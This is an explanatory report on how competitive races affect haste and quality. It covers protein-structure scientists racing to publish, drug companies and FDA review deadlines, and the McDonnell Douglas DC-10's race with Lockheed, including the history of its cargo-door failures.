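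Their own model has two scientists who may be working on the same project, neither knowing how far the other has got. Each first decides how much to invest in getting the project started, for example by trying to grow a protein crystal. A scientist who succeeds then chooses a maturation period, *m*, which is how long to work before publishing. Quality, *Q*, rises with *m*, but each extra month adds less than the one before. The value of the finished project is its quality multiplied by its potential, *P*, which depends on how important the question is. The scientist chooses *m* to maximise

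e^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [π*a* + (1 − π)*b*]

Here, *r* is the rate at which delay reduces the project's value, π is the chance of publishing first, *a* is the winner's share of the credit and *b* is the runner-up's smaller share. A longer maturation period raises quality but lowers π.

Suppose each month of work closes about a tenth of the gap between a project's current quality and the best possible, and each month of delay reduces the project's value by 1%. A scientist who is sure she has no rival would publish after 24 months, at 91% of the best possible quality. Now suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival started up to a year before or after her, and that the runner-up gets half the winner's credit. If the rival reasons the same way, both publish after about 14 months, at 75% quality. If the runner-up gets no credit, they publish after about 8 months, at 56%.

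The reward for coming second can therefore matter as much as the presence of a rival, and whoever gives the reward can change it. Tiokhin and Derex report that the journals *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have done so with "scoop protection". Each journal will publish findings identical to ones it has already published, so a scientist who comes second still gets some reward.

In the model, both scientists invest more in starting a project with greater potential, so each is more likely to have a rival. Hill and Stein therefore predict that scientists will rush the most important projects most and do them worst. A project's potential, *P*, has no direct effect on how long a scientist works on it, because it multiplies every outcome alike.

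### Measuring haste in the Protein Data Bank

They tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971 that held nearly 150,000 structures by the end of their study period. Most of its contributors use X-ray crystallography. They grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and build a model of the atoms that fits the pattern of scattered rays. A scientist can improve the result by spending more time on the crystal or the model.

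The archive has objective scores for how well a scientist did the work, regardless of how important the protein is. Hill and Stein combined three of them into one quality index:

- Resolution measures how fine a detail the X-ray data capture, in units of a ten-billionth of a metre. Below 1.5, scientists can make out individual atoms, and above 4, the positions of single atoms are meaningless.
- R-free measures how badly the model fits about 10% of the data, which the scientist sets aside while building it.
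- Ramachandran outliers are places where the model bends the protein's backbone at an implausible angle, usually by mistake.

The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so scientists can't inflate them.

Nobody recorded how promising each protein looked beforehand, so Hill and Stein estimated it by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure. They used only facts available at the start, such as the protein's type, the species it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions account for about 18% of the variation in citation rankings, but citations also depend on things that no scientist could have known at the start.

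They measured speed as the time from the X-ray session to the deposit of the finished structure. This leaves out growing the crystal, which is often the slowest step, so they treat their speed results more cautiously than their quality results. The final sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein, and 16,215 of them came from ordinary university and company laboratories.

In the ordinary laboratories, Hill and Stein compared high-potential proteins (the 90th percentile) with low-potential ones (the 10th). About 6% of low-potential structures were in a race, meaning that a second team had deposited the same structure before the first team's became public. The share was about 4 percentage points higher for high-potential structures. Scientists also finished these about two and a half months (11%) sooner, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough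 to move an average structure down to about the 24th percentile.

This loss of quality is large enough to matter to users. Chemists who design drugs to fit a protein need a resolution of about 2.5 or better and an R-free of 0.25 or lower. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories miss the resolution threshold, and about 45% miss the R-free threshold. Fewer drugs target proteins whose best available structure doesn't meet these thresholds.

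Hill and Stein tested two other possible explanations for the difference in quality. The first is that important proteins are harder to solve. Larger proteins are harder, but adjusting for size shrank the difference by only about a tenth. The second is that careless scientists choose famous proteins. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, they still found a difference in quality of about 0.5 standard deviations. The difference in speed became smaller in that comparison and could have been due to chance.

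### Laboratories with less reason to race

Structural-genomics groups care much less about being first than other contributors to the archive do, and they are the closest example in this research of a field without a race. These publicly funded teams aim to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins and make later discoveries easier. Only 19% of their structures ever appear in a journal article, compared with 83% of those from other laboratories.

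Quality fell more steeply with a protein's potential in ordinary laboratories than in these groups. If high-potential proteins were merely harder, it should have fallen equally steeply in both. Both did about equally good work on the least promising proteins, and the gap widened as potential rose. Hill and Stein attribute the extra fall to competition. They estimate that competition made ordinary laboratories finish high-potential structures more than four months sooner than low-potential ones, cutting the time by about 20%, and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

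The quality of the structural-genomics groups' work also fell somewhat as a protein's potential rose. Perhaps they race a little too, or perhaps high-potential proteins are harder in ways that size doesn't capture. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a conservative figure because it assumes that racing caused none of the fall in these groups. But the figure also assumes that hidden difficulty affects both kinds of laboratory equally. The structural-genomics groups worked on simpler proteins and credited about eight people per structure instead of five, so a difficult protein may have caused them less trouble for reasons unrelated to rivals.

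The structural-genomics groups, which weren't racing, were also much faster. They took 0.6 years on average from X-ray session to deposit, against 1.7 years in the ordinary laboratories. One reason is that they rarely wrote a paper to go with a structure, and easier proteins and bigger teams probably helped. The effect of racing appears only within each kind of laboratory, so comparing these averages alone would wrongly suggest that racing slows scientists down. As a structure's potential rose, the ordinary laboratories spent less time on it, while the structural-genomics groups spent slightly more.

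This comparison removes too much rivalry to support a guess about American AI companies, because structural genomics scientists had little to gain from beating anyone, at home or abroad. The archive's contributors also work in many countries, and Hill and Stein's measure of competition treats a rival in the next building the same as one abroad. So their results concern rivalry in general and can't show whether a domestic rival causes more or less haste than a foreign one.

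### Trying to isolate the rival

The evidence is less clear when Hill and Stein directly compare structures that were in a race with those that were not. After adjusting for size, teams in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but their work was no worse. Hill and Stein point out that the archive records only races that happened, while scientists respond to the threat of a race, and many hurry because of a rival who never appears.

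Poor measurement of rivalry can't be the whole explanation, because it should weaken the effects on speed and quality in the same proportion, and only the effect on quality disappeared. Part of the reason may be that the sample includes only the first structure released for each protein. The data therefore include only the winner of each race, which will usually be the quicker team and may also be the more skilled one.

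To get around this, Hill and Stein compared human proteins with those from other species, which are often similar. Human proteins attract more scientists because of their medical uses, and they were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Laboratories finished them about two months sooner but did the work about 0.2 standard deviations worse, even though they were, if anything, slightly less complex. This supports the idea that rivalry lowers quality, provided that human proteins don't differ in some other way that affects how well scientists solve them.

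Hill and Stein also ran an experiment by email. They asked active structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, and 309 of about 3,000 replied. Some, chosen at random, were told that another team was almost certainly working on something very similar, and others that this was very unlikely. The first group expected to submit a paper after 11 months, and the second after 17.

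They were also slightly less willing to carry out six kinds of check before submitting. Their average score for all six fell by 3.4%, and their scores for the two most demanding checks, repeating the key experiments and running additional ones, fell by 5% to 10%. It's odd that the time fell by a third but their willingness to check fell so little. Perhaps the scientists would have worked longer hours, or perhaps they didn't like to admit, even anonymously, that they would skip checks.

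Hill and Stein put the same questions to researchers in other sciences, from ecology to optics. They contacted nearly 100,000 people in all and received 8,237 complete answers. In every field, a probable rival made researchers plan to finish sooner, and in nearly every field it made them plan fewer checks. Only about 8% of those contacted gave complete answers, so they may not be typical, and all of them were describing an imaginary project.

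Hill and Stein expect the pattern wherever people agree in advance about which projects are valuable, people lose something by coming second, and quality comes from steady work. The last condition fits testing an airliner better than searching for a new drug, which depends more on luck.

### The cost of repairing rushed work

Rushed work does less damage if someone repairs it later. Hill and Stein compared the best version of each protein structure deposited since the original with the quality they would have expected if structural-genomics groups had done the original work. The later versions closed about 75% of the gap between the original structures and that expected quality.

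How long such repairs take depends on whether the second team can build on what the first one did. Hill and Stein contrast two cases. In 1960, the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of proteins from more than 700 species of birds. If he had rushed and stopped at 350, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. For the second case, suppose a biologist could determine a protein's structure at a resolution of 2.5 in a year, but rushes and publishes after six months at a coarser resolution of 3. Anyone who wants 2.5 must grow a new crystal and start almost from scratch, which takes another year. The two teams together spend 18 months on a result that one careful team could have produced in 12.

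Replicating a typical structure costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein use that figure to calculate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that competition had made worse. Using a range of costs per structure widens the estimate to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

These sums cover only the expense of redoing the work. They don't subtract whatever other scientists gained from getting a rough structure, which is good enough for some purposes, months earlier. They also exclude injuries, because a poor protein structure can delay a drug but doesn't hurt anyone directly. In industries where a rushed product can kill its users, a better version a few years later repairs much less of the damage.

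## Drug companies racing to market

Companies racing to bring a new drug to market in the United States, whether domestic or foreign, cannot legally sell it until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. American law requires this approval because a rushed drug can injure the people who take it.

A new drug takes 10 to 15 years on average to get from discovery to approval, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development* (DiMasi and Paquette, 2004). A company first looks for a promising compound and tests it in the laboratory and in animals. It then applies to the FDA to begin trials in people. Phase I usually tests the drug in a small group of volunteers to find what dose people can tolerate. In Phase II, doctors give the drug to patients and look for signs that it works. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment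 in a larger group. The company then sends its results to the FDA, whose reviewers weigh the benefits against the risks and decide which warnings go on the label.

Most drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved. BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade body, found that 30.7% of drugs in Phase II went on to Phase III. A cancer drug entering Phase I had about a one-in-twenty chance of approval, and a drug for blood diseases about one in four. A company with a rival ahead of it in Phase II has good reason to keep going, because the rival's drug will probably fail.

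### How close the races are

DiMasi and Paquette, of Tufts University's Center for the Study of Drug Development, sorted drugs into classes. Drugs in a class have a similar structure or act on the body in the same way, and doctors use them mainly for the same illnesses. The study covered 72 classes in which the FDA approved the first drug between 1960 and 1998, and the 235 later drugs that had joined those classes by 2003.

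The first drug in a class came to have a much shorter lead over the second. Tagamet, the first of a class of drugs that reduce stomach acid, had the American market to itself for almost six years after its approval in 1977. The FDA approved Aggrastat, which stops blood cells from clumping, in May 1998, four days before its competitor Integrilin. It approved two fertility hormones, Gonal-F and Follistim, on the same day in 1997.

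The Tufts centre later repeated the exercise with 40 classes whose first drug won approval between 1998 and 2011.

| When the FDA approved the first drug | Median lead over the second drug | Later drugs that had already started Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 10.2 years | 10% |
| 1995–1998 | 1.2 years | 83% |
| 1998–2004 | 4.7 years | – |
| 2005–2011 | 2.3 years | 83% |
| 1998–2011, all classes | 2.7 years | 60% |

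The figure of 83% appears twice by coincidence, which has caused some confusion. The earlier figure, from DiMasi and Paquette, represents 15 of 18 drugs. The later one, from the centre's 2015 report, covers only 2005–2011. The share for the whole period from 1998 to 2011 is 60%, according to the breakdown in Mezher's *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals* (2015). The press release, which the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials published as *Tufts CSDD says drug companies are in competitive development races* (2015), gave the 83% without dates, so a reader could easily apply it to the whole period.

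The first drug's lead did not shrink steadily. On DiMasi and Paquette's list, the median lead was 3 years in the early 1990s and 1.2 years in the late 1990s, but the later figure is based on only 18 classes. Applied Clinical Trials reports a median of 4.7 years for 1998–2004, although the Tufts centre drew it from a different sample. In *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes*, DiMasi and Chakravarthy (2016) found a median of 2.7 years across 43 classes.

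The Tufts researchers conclude that companies in the same class are racing each other, rather than waiting for one drug to succeed and then copying it. The Phase II shares are weaker evidence for this than they appear. If the FDA approved the first drug in a class in 2009 and another company immediately started work on a copy, the copy would take 10 to 15 years to develop and reach the market between 2019 and 2024. A study of the drugs on sale in 2014 would miss it and include only companies that had started before the first approval. The high share of early starters in recent classes is therefore partly a result of the study's method.

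DiMasi and Paquette thought this problem was minor because companies have little to gain from adding another drug to a class that already has several. That is plausible, but it is based on incentives rather than a count of the missing drugs.

Their evidence on leads is stronger. They searched for drugs approved between 1995 and 1998 that had no competitor yet but might still get one, and found only five with a similar drug in trials. Counting all five as long leads would raise the median lead from 1.2 years to just 1.7. No company can copy a drug in four days, so when two approvals come that close together, both companies must have been at work for years without knowing which would finish first.

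In a substantial number of drug classes, the first drug approved was not the first to enter human trials. The company that began testing later had either moved faster or had fewer setbacks.

### What second place is worth

Drug companies can usually each patent their own molecule, so winning matters less than it does in models of patent races, where the winner takes the whole prize. According to a 2015 press release, companies had filed a patent somewhere in the world on every later drug before the FDA approved the first drug in its class.

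A later drug can also be better. About a third of the later drugs in DiMasi and Paquette's study received a priority rating from the FDA, which the agency reserves for drugs that seem to improve on existing treatment. In 57% of the classes, at least one later drug did. Other later drugs compete on price. Among 20 drugs that joined existing classes between 1995 and 1999, the average launch price was 26% below that of the most expensive drug in the class. Industry managers told DiMasi and Paquette that their companies increasingly aimed to have the best drug in a class instead of the first.

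Many drug races are therefore mild, judged by what a firm would lose by finishing six months late. A company that comes second still has a product to sell, and doctors may prefer it. In Hill and Stein's model of scientists who race to publish, a larger reward for the runner-up makes both racers take more time. Drug companies may respond the same way, but the Tufts studies didn't measure how carefully they worked.

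They also give little evidence of how much time rivalry saved, because they don't compare drugs that had a rival in development with similar drugs that had none.

### Whether rivals drive the spending

Companies can finish at about the same time without reacting to each other. If a university laboratory discovers how a disease works, ten companies may read the same article and start similar projects. DiMasi and Paquette list this among the causes of shorter leads. As companies moved from screening compounds at random to designing them around a known target, more of them worked on the same class of drug at the same time. Stronger competition from generic drugs after 1984 also gave companies a reason to bring new drugs to market sooner.

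*Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) directly examined how drug companies react to their rivals, using internal records on individual research programmes from ten major companies. In a winner-take-all race, the companies would face a prisoner's dilemma in which each spends more because the others do. A rise in one company's research budget should then affect its rivals' budgets.

Cockburn and Henderson found little sign of racing in the records. After they adjusted for events that affected all the companies, rivals' investments were only weakly correlated. When rivals' research went well, a company's own research also tended to be more productive. If each success had used up part of a fixed prize, the company's research should have become less productive. Cockburn and Henderson think the companies were learning from each other's results.

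They don't claim to have ruled out racing, since theorists can build a model of strategic rivals to fit almost any pattern of spending. Their evidence also concerns drug discovery, whereas the strongest Tufts evidence concerns the later stages. Both accounts could be right, because a company might choose its research projects for scientific reasons and begin to hurry only when it learns that a rival has a similar drug in trials.

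Both groups depended on the industry they studied. The Tufts centre receives part of its funding from drug companies and trade associations. *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D* (DiMasi and Faden, 2011) discloses a grant from the industry's main American lobby group, and DiMasi has consulted for drug companies and testified as an expert in their lawsuits. The finding that companies race helps them answer critics who accuse them of wasting money on "me-too" drugs that imitate existing ones. Anyone can check the leads against public approval dates, but the dates on which trials began come partly from the centre's own databases and are harder to verify. Cockburn and Henderson relied on ten companies for their data, though it is less clear which finding those companies would have preferred.

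### Price competition and factory quality

None of these studies measured whether having a rival led companies to run worse trials. The clearest link between competition and drug quality appears later, when many companies make the same older drug.

Since 1984, companies have been able to sell a generic, which is a copy of an existing drug, without repeating the clinical trials, provided they show the FDA that their version is equivalent to the original. They can't change what is in the drug, but they have considerable freedom in how to make it. For example, the FDA's manufacturing rules require training for factory staff, but managers decide how to train them and how rigorous the training is.

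In *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018) measured competition using the FDA's public list of approved products and compared it with recall records. They examined 939 recalls by 64 companies between 2002 and 2014, according to Roddel's *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry* (2018), written for the University of Notre Dame.

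More competition was associated with more recalls in the two most serious categories, which cover defects that could kill patients or cause them treatable harm, and with fewer in the mildest category, which includes minor labelling errors. Ball and colleagues suggest that companies relaxed their quality standards and used their discretion to avoid minor recalls. Managers have little choice about recalling a tablet that could kill someone, but they can decide that a small fault doesn't justify a recall. If competition had made factories more careful, serious recalls should have become rarer too.

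This is only a correlation, and drugs with many manufacturers may differ from others in ways that also affect recalls. Economic theory is also inconclusive. Ball and colleagues note that competition improves quality when a regulator fixes the price, because quality is then the only way to attract buyers. Earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about how competition affects quality when companies set their own prices.

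A generic manufacturer that cuts quality also has a different motive from a company racing to be first, since it is mainly trying to save money rather than time. But both have a reason to reduce safety margins that customers can't see, and patients can't tell from a tablet how well it was made.

### When the regulator hurries

A company can't skip the FDA's review, but politicians can shorten it. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the agency took too long to approve drugs. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines of six months for a priority drug and twelve for an ordinary one. The deadline for ordinary drugs fell to ten months in 1997. By 2008, the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency spent reviewing new drugs.

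In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined whether the deadlines affected safety by comparing drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted how many in each group later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind the agency puts on a label. In their first results, 14% of the near-deadline drugs had one of these outcomes, compared with 3% of the others.

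The FDA objected that it could not reproduce these numbers. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but replied that the agency's records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others.

That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. With so few cases, a few errors matter a great deal. The two sides also seem to have disagreed about which drugs counted as near the deadline. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that an FDA official said the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline. In Carpenter's corrected data, only 28% did.

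A later and larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), covered 337 drugs and defined a near-deadline approval as one in the last two months before the deadline. The odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high for these drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. A drug that otherwise had a 5% chance of a new warning would have about a 15% chance if approved near the deadline.

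Carpenter and colleagues suspect the trouble arises in the last weeks of a review, when officials consult outside experts and write the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained that they had too little time for this work. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers.

Another possible explanation is that the drugs approved near the deadline were harder to evaluate. If an application raises hard questions, reviewers will need all the time they have, and the drug may cause trouble later even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, but they could match the drugs only on recorded characteristics.

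In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-examined the question using data they had cleaned and additional drug characteristics, and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so this challenge came partly from the agency under criticism.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), by Downing, Ross and colleagues, followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near the review deadline (95% confidence interval: 1.19 to 3.05), but about half as frequent among drugs reviewed in under 200 days. A quick review was therefore not dangerous in itself. The most likely explanation is that easy applications pass quickly and hard ones run up to the deadline, which would also explain part of Carpenter's result.

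*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined drugs approved near informal deadlines, including the days before major national holidays, when officials want to finish pending work. These drugs later had significantly more reports of hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. Holidays help separate the effect of haste from the difficulty of the drug, because a drug doesn't become harder to assess when a holiday is near, although officials may still choose which files to finish first.

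Together, these studies make it fairly likely that hurried reviews let some problems through, but they don't establish how many. They also don't connect the haste to rivalry between companies. The FDA would have had the same deadline for a drug with no competitor.

### Vioxx and its rivals

Vioxx, a painkiller from the American company Merck, is the obvious case to examine for damage caused by a race. It belonged to a new class of drugs called COX-2 inhibitors. The FDA approved the first of these, Celebrex, on 31 December 1998, and Vioxx 140 days later, on 20 May 1999. Vioxx left the market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Another competitor, Bextra, followed in 2005. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that Vioxx and Bextra were among the drugs that were approved near a deadline and later caused problems.

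The dates show that the two companies were in a close race, but it would take evidence from inside Merck to establish that it left out a test because of Celebrex. Merck could hardly have redesigned its main trials in the 140 days between the approvals, though it may have known about its rival long before then.

The same list of troubled drugs gives some reason for doubt. Rezulin, a diabetes drug, was the first in its class and had no direct competitor on the American market for 2.3 years. It was withdrawn in 2000 because it damaged the liver. Baycol, a cholesterol drug, belonged to a class that dated from 1987, so it could not have been first. It was withdrawn in 2001 because it damaged muscles. The drugs that failed thus included ones that came first, a close second and long after the leader. However, five notorious drugs are too few to reveal a pattern, and Rezulin's maker may have been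 hurrying to stay ahead of a rival still in trials.

An ordinary approval trial can also miss this kind of harm, even when it is run properly. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common*. Suppose 1% of the patients who need a painkiller have a heart attack in a normal year, and a new drug raises this to 1.5%. If a company gives the drug to 500 people and a placebo to another 500 for six months, it should expect three or four heart attacks in the drug group and two or three in the placebo group. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. But if a million people then took the drug for a year, it would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks.

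A company can reduce this risk by running a larger or longer trial than the FDA requires. A close rival makes this safety margin more expensive, because each extra month of testing may mean lost sales. A race could therefore make a drug more dangerous even if every company passed every required test.

### What approval before sale protects

The need for approval changes which shortcuts help a company win. The invented shipyard Southline gained six months by dropping 100 tests. A drug company that dropped Phase III would usually gain nothing, since the FDA would refuse to approve its drug. Drug companies have to spend money on ways to save time that leave the required tests in place, such as recruiting patients at more hospitals or preparing a factory before the results arrive.

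The rule also binds every competitor in the American market. In Polborn's model of dangerous technologies, a legal minimum level of restraint protects people even when each player expects the worst of the others. FDA approval works similarly, because a company that wants to complete Phase III doesn't need to trust its rival to do the same.

This protection covers only what the regulator requires and can check. Companies still largely decide how far to go beyond the required trials, how strictly to run their factories and how hard to look for harm after a drug is on sale. Critics have proposed extending the protection by requiring companies to test each new drug in a trial against the best existing drug for the same illness. DiMasi and Paquette oppose such hurdles, partly because patients who don't respond to one drug in a class may respond to another.

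Many risks emerge only after approval. Of the 222 drugs that Downing and colleagues followed, 32% later had at least one significant safety problem. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports 61 black box warnings, 59 other safety announcements and only three withdrawals over a typical follow-up of nearly twelve years. Regulators had let through many drugs with unknown risks but few that they later considered too dangerous to sell. These figures exclude the dangerous drugs that trials kept off the market, and stopping those is probably the larger benefit of requiring approval.

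Regulators can also let companies start selling a drug sooner. Under accelerated approval, the FDA allows sales based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and the company completes the decisive trial later. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes two cases that ended badly. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it had a modest effect on tumour growth. The later trial did not show that patients lived longer, and the agency revoked the approval in 2011. Makena, a drug to prevent premature births, won accelerated approval in 2011 and stayed on sale until 2023, although it turned out to have no meaningful benefit.

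In the meantime, patients bore the risks of drugs that had not been shown to help them. Early approval also leaves a company with less to gain from finishing the decisive trial quickly. Before approval, each month of delay costs it sales. Once the drug is on sale, the trial's result can only preserve those sales or end them.

Accelerated approval often leaves safety questions open too. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them, typically about two years after approval. Most of these actions added a warning to the label, and two drugs left the market for safety reasons. These numbers alone don't show that early approval was a mistake, because the risk may well be worth taking for a patient with a fatal cancer and no other treatment.

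The FDA has shifted from judging drugs mainly before sale to judging them throughout their life, according to *Timeliness of Postmarket Studies for New Pharmaceuticals Approved Between 2009 and 2012* (Wallach, Egilman and colleagues, 2018). In 2007 Congress gave the agency stronger powers to order studies of drugs already on sale and to change their labels. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, examined whether it then acted sooner. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that, across 560 drugs, the overall time to the first safety action did not change, though some kinds of action came earlier.

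Checks after sale are weaker than a requirement for approval, because a harmful drug stays on sale until someone notices the harm and acts on it, whereas a drug that nobody has reviewed can't be sold at all. This difference matters more when the regulator is short of staff. In April 2025 the FDA cut about 3,500 positions, more than one in six of its employees. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* warns that the cuts could slow both the review of new drugs and the detection of harm from drugs already in use. Slower reviews would delay every company in the race. If detection also slowed, more patients would take a drug before anyone found the harms its trials had missed.

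## Jet airliners built by rival American firms

The Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new airliner's design as safe before American airlines can carry passengers in it. It approved the DC-10, a large jet that McDonnell Douglas built in a race against Lockheed. The jet's rear cargo door could look locked when it wasn't. In 1974 one of these doors blew open near Paris, and 346 people died. *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia article on engineering ethics, links the jet's accidents to the company's haste to beat Lockheed. But Lockheed was in the same race, and its jet had a much better safety record.

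### Three manufacturers in a market for two

*Competition in the Wide-Body Aircraft Market* (Cabral and Kretschmer, 2001) reports that Douglas's DC-3, a propeller plane, had as much as 95% of its market in the years after the Second World War. Douglas lost its lead when airlines switched to jets. Boeing's 707 competed with Douglas's DC-8, and Boeing then added a smaller jet, the 727. By the mid-1960s Boeing had built more than a third of all the planes in the air. Douglas merged with McDonnell Aircraft in 1967, and the new company hoped the DC-10 would help it catch up with Boeing.

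In 1965 Boeing agreed to build the 747 for Pan Am, with room for almost three times as many passengers as existing jets. American Airlines thought this was too big and asked the manufacturers for a smaller wide-body, meaning a jet with two aisles. Boeing was busy with the 747, but Lockheed took up the idea. It hired one of Boeing's senior engineers and moved staff over from its work on a supersonic airliner. McDonnell Douglas followed three months later, although the industry expected the market to support only two manufacturers and Boeing was already one.

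McDonnell Douglas made up the three months by producing its first blueprints in six months, while Lockheed took nine. In September 1967 the companies sent proposals to the airlines within a few weeks of each other. The two designs had nearly the same size, range, speed and running costs. Airlines generally preferred Lockheed's engineering but trusted McDonnell Douglas more as a company.

Losing would be expensive, because aircraft become cheaper to build with practice. Both companies expected to sell their jets for $15 million to $17 million each. The first jet would cost about $100 million to produce, and the cost would fall by about 23% each time the total number built doubled, reaching about $20 million for the 75th and $15.5 million for the 150th. A company that had built half as many jets as its rival would therefore lose money at a price that let the rival break even. A small early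 lead in orders could keep growing, which made the race highly decisive.

Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas submitted their first bids in February 1968, with prices within $200,000 of each other. American Airlines chose McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 on 19 February. Lockheed then won the next three large orders, which put McDonnell Douglas under pressure to give up. American could cancel its order unless two more airlines ordered the DC-10 within ninety days. United Airlines, the next big customer, wanted General Electric engines, but Lockheed had chosen Rolls-Royce and refused to offer anything else. United ordered the DC-10 in April. All three manufacturers stayed in the market, and both Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas eventually made huge losses.

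The DC-10 carried its first passengers on 5 August 1971, almost nine months before Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar did on 26 April 1972, according to Davies in *The Story of Pan Am's Lockheed L-1011 TriStar*. He dates their first flights to 24 October and 16 November 1970, 23 days apart, but sources disagree about when the DC-10 first flew. Measured from the first orders, development took about three and a half years for the DC-10 and about four for the L-1011. No similar jet was built without a rival, so it is unclear how much time the race saved.

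Some of Lockheed's delay came from its engine supplier. Rolls-Royce had designed fan blades from a new material lighter than titanium. Airlines didn't trust it and insisted that the company develop titanium blades as well. They were right, because the new blades broke in a standard test in which engineers fire a chicken into a running engine. The extra cost helped push Rolls-Royce into bankruptcy. In 1971 Lockheed's president negotiated a rescue in which the British government paid the engine's additional development costs and the US government guaranteed Lockheed's loans. The US Senate approved the guarantee by a single vote, which kept the race's second competitor in business.

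### How the cargo door failed

As an airliner climbs, the air pressure inside becomes higher than the pressure outside and pushes outwards on the doors. Some doors are larger than their openings, so this pressure holds them shut. The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards and needed latches to resist the pressure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air accidents, and the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor* (1973) describes how the door worked:

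1. An electric motor turned four latches around rollers on the door sill. Once the latches had turned far enough, pressure on the door could no longer force them back.
2. A ground worker pulled down a handle on the outside. This slid a lockpin behind each latch, closed a small vent in the door and switched off a warning light in the cockpit.
3. If the latches hadn't turned far enough, the lockpins would be blocked. The handle would then stay up and the vent would stay open, which would stop the cabin from reaching a dangerous pressure.

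The third step was unreliable because parts of the mechanism could bend. In a test after the first accident, the manufacturer found that about 120 pounds of force would close the handle even with the lockpins out of place. The bending could also switch off the warning light. The door would then look locked from both the ground and the cockpit.

When the latches were only partly turned, the force on the door passed through the mechanism to two bolts. A pressure difference of about 4.5 pounds per square inch between inside and outside was enough to break them. The FAA gives the door's area as about 20 square feet, so the total force on the door at that pressure was roughly 13,000 pounds.

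Losing the door was more dangerous because the floor above it gave way. Air rushed out of the cargo compartment while the passenger cabin was still at full pressure. The DC-10's other cargo compartments had vents that let air through from the cabin, but this one had none, so the cabin air pressed down on the floor. A pressure of 4.5 pounds per square inch puts about 650 pounds on each square foot of floor. The floor was built to hold people and seats, since one strong enough to resist the pressure would have been too heavy to be economical.

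When the floor collapsed, it damaged the cables that ran through its beams from the cockpit to the tail and the rear engine. The DC-10 had three hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces, so that it could lose one and keep flying, and all three survived the first accident. But the pilots used the cables to control the tail, and a single floor collapse could cut all of those cables.

### The warnings before Paris

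In July 1970, more than a year before the DC-10 carried passengers, McDonnell Douglas saw a cargo door blow off and the floor collapse during a pressure test on the ground. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) describes the test as virtually identical to the later accidents. The FAA still approved a design that relied on the vent staying open whenever the latches failed to close.

By the end of May 1972, three airlines had reported that the electric motor sometimes failed to close the latches. McDonnell Douglas recommended thicker wires to give the motor more power. American Airlines was not obliged to fit them and hadn't done so by 12 June, when a worker in Detroit had trouble closing the door of one of its DC-10s. He forced the handle down with his knee. The vent looked crooked, so he showed it to a mechanic, who let the plane leave.

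The door blew off over Windsor, Ontario, at about 11,750 feet. The pilots lost the rudder and the rear engine, and they needed far more force than usual to raise or lower the nose. They got back to Detroit and controlled the plane on the runway with uneven reverse thrust from the wing engines. All 67 people on board survived, 11 of them with minor injuries. The part of the floor that collapsed was under a lounge with no passenger seats.

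Two weeks later, the engineer Dan Applegate wrote a memo to his manager at Convair, the General Dynamics division subcontracted to work on the cargo doors. As Design News summarises it, he warned that successive changes had made the door less safe, and he called the planned repairs "Bandaid fixes". He expected DC-10s to crash during their twenty or more years in service unless the company changed the design. He argued that even a perfect door would not be enough, because a bomb or a collision could also let the air out below the floor and leave the pilots without controls.

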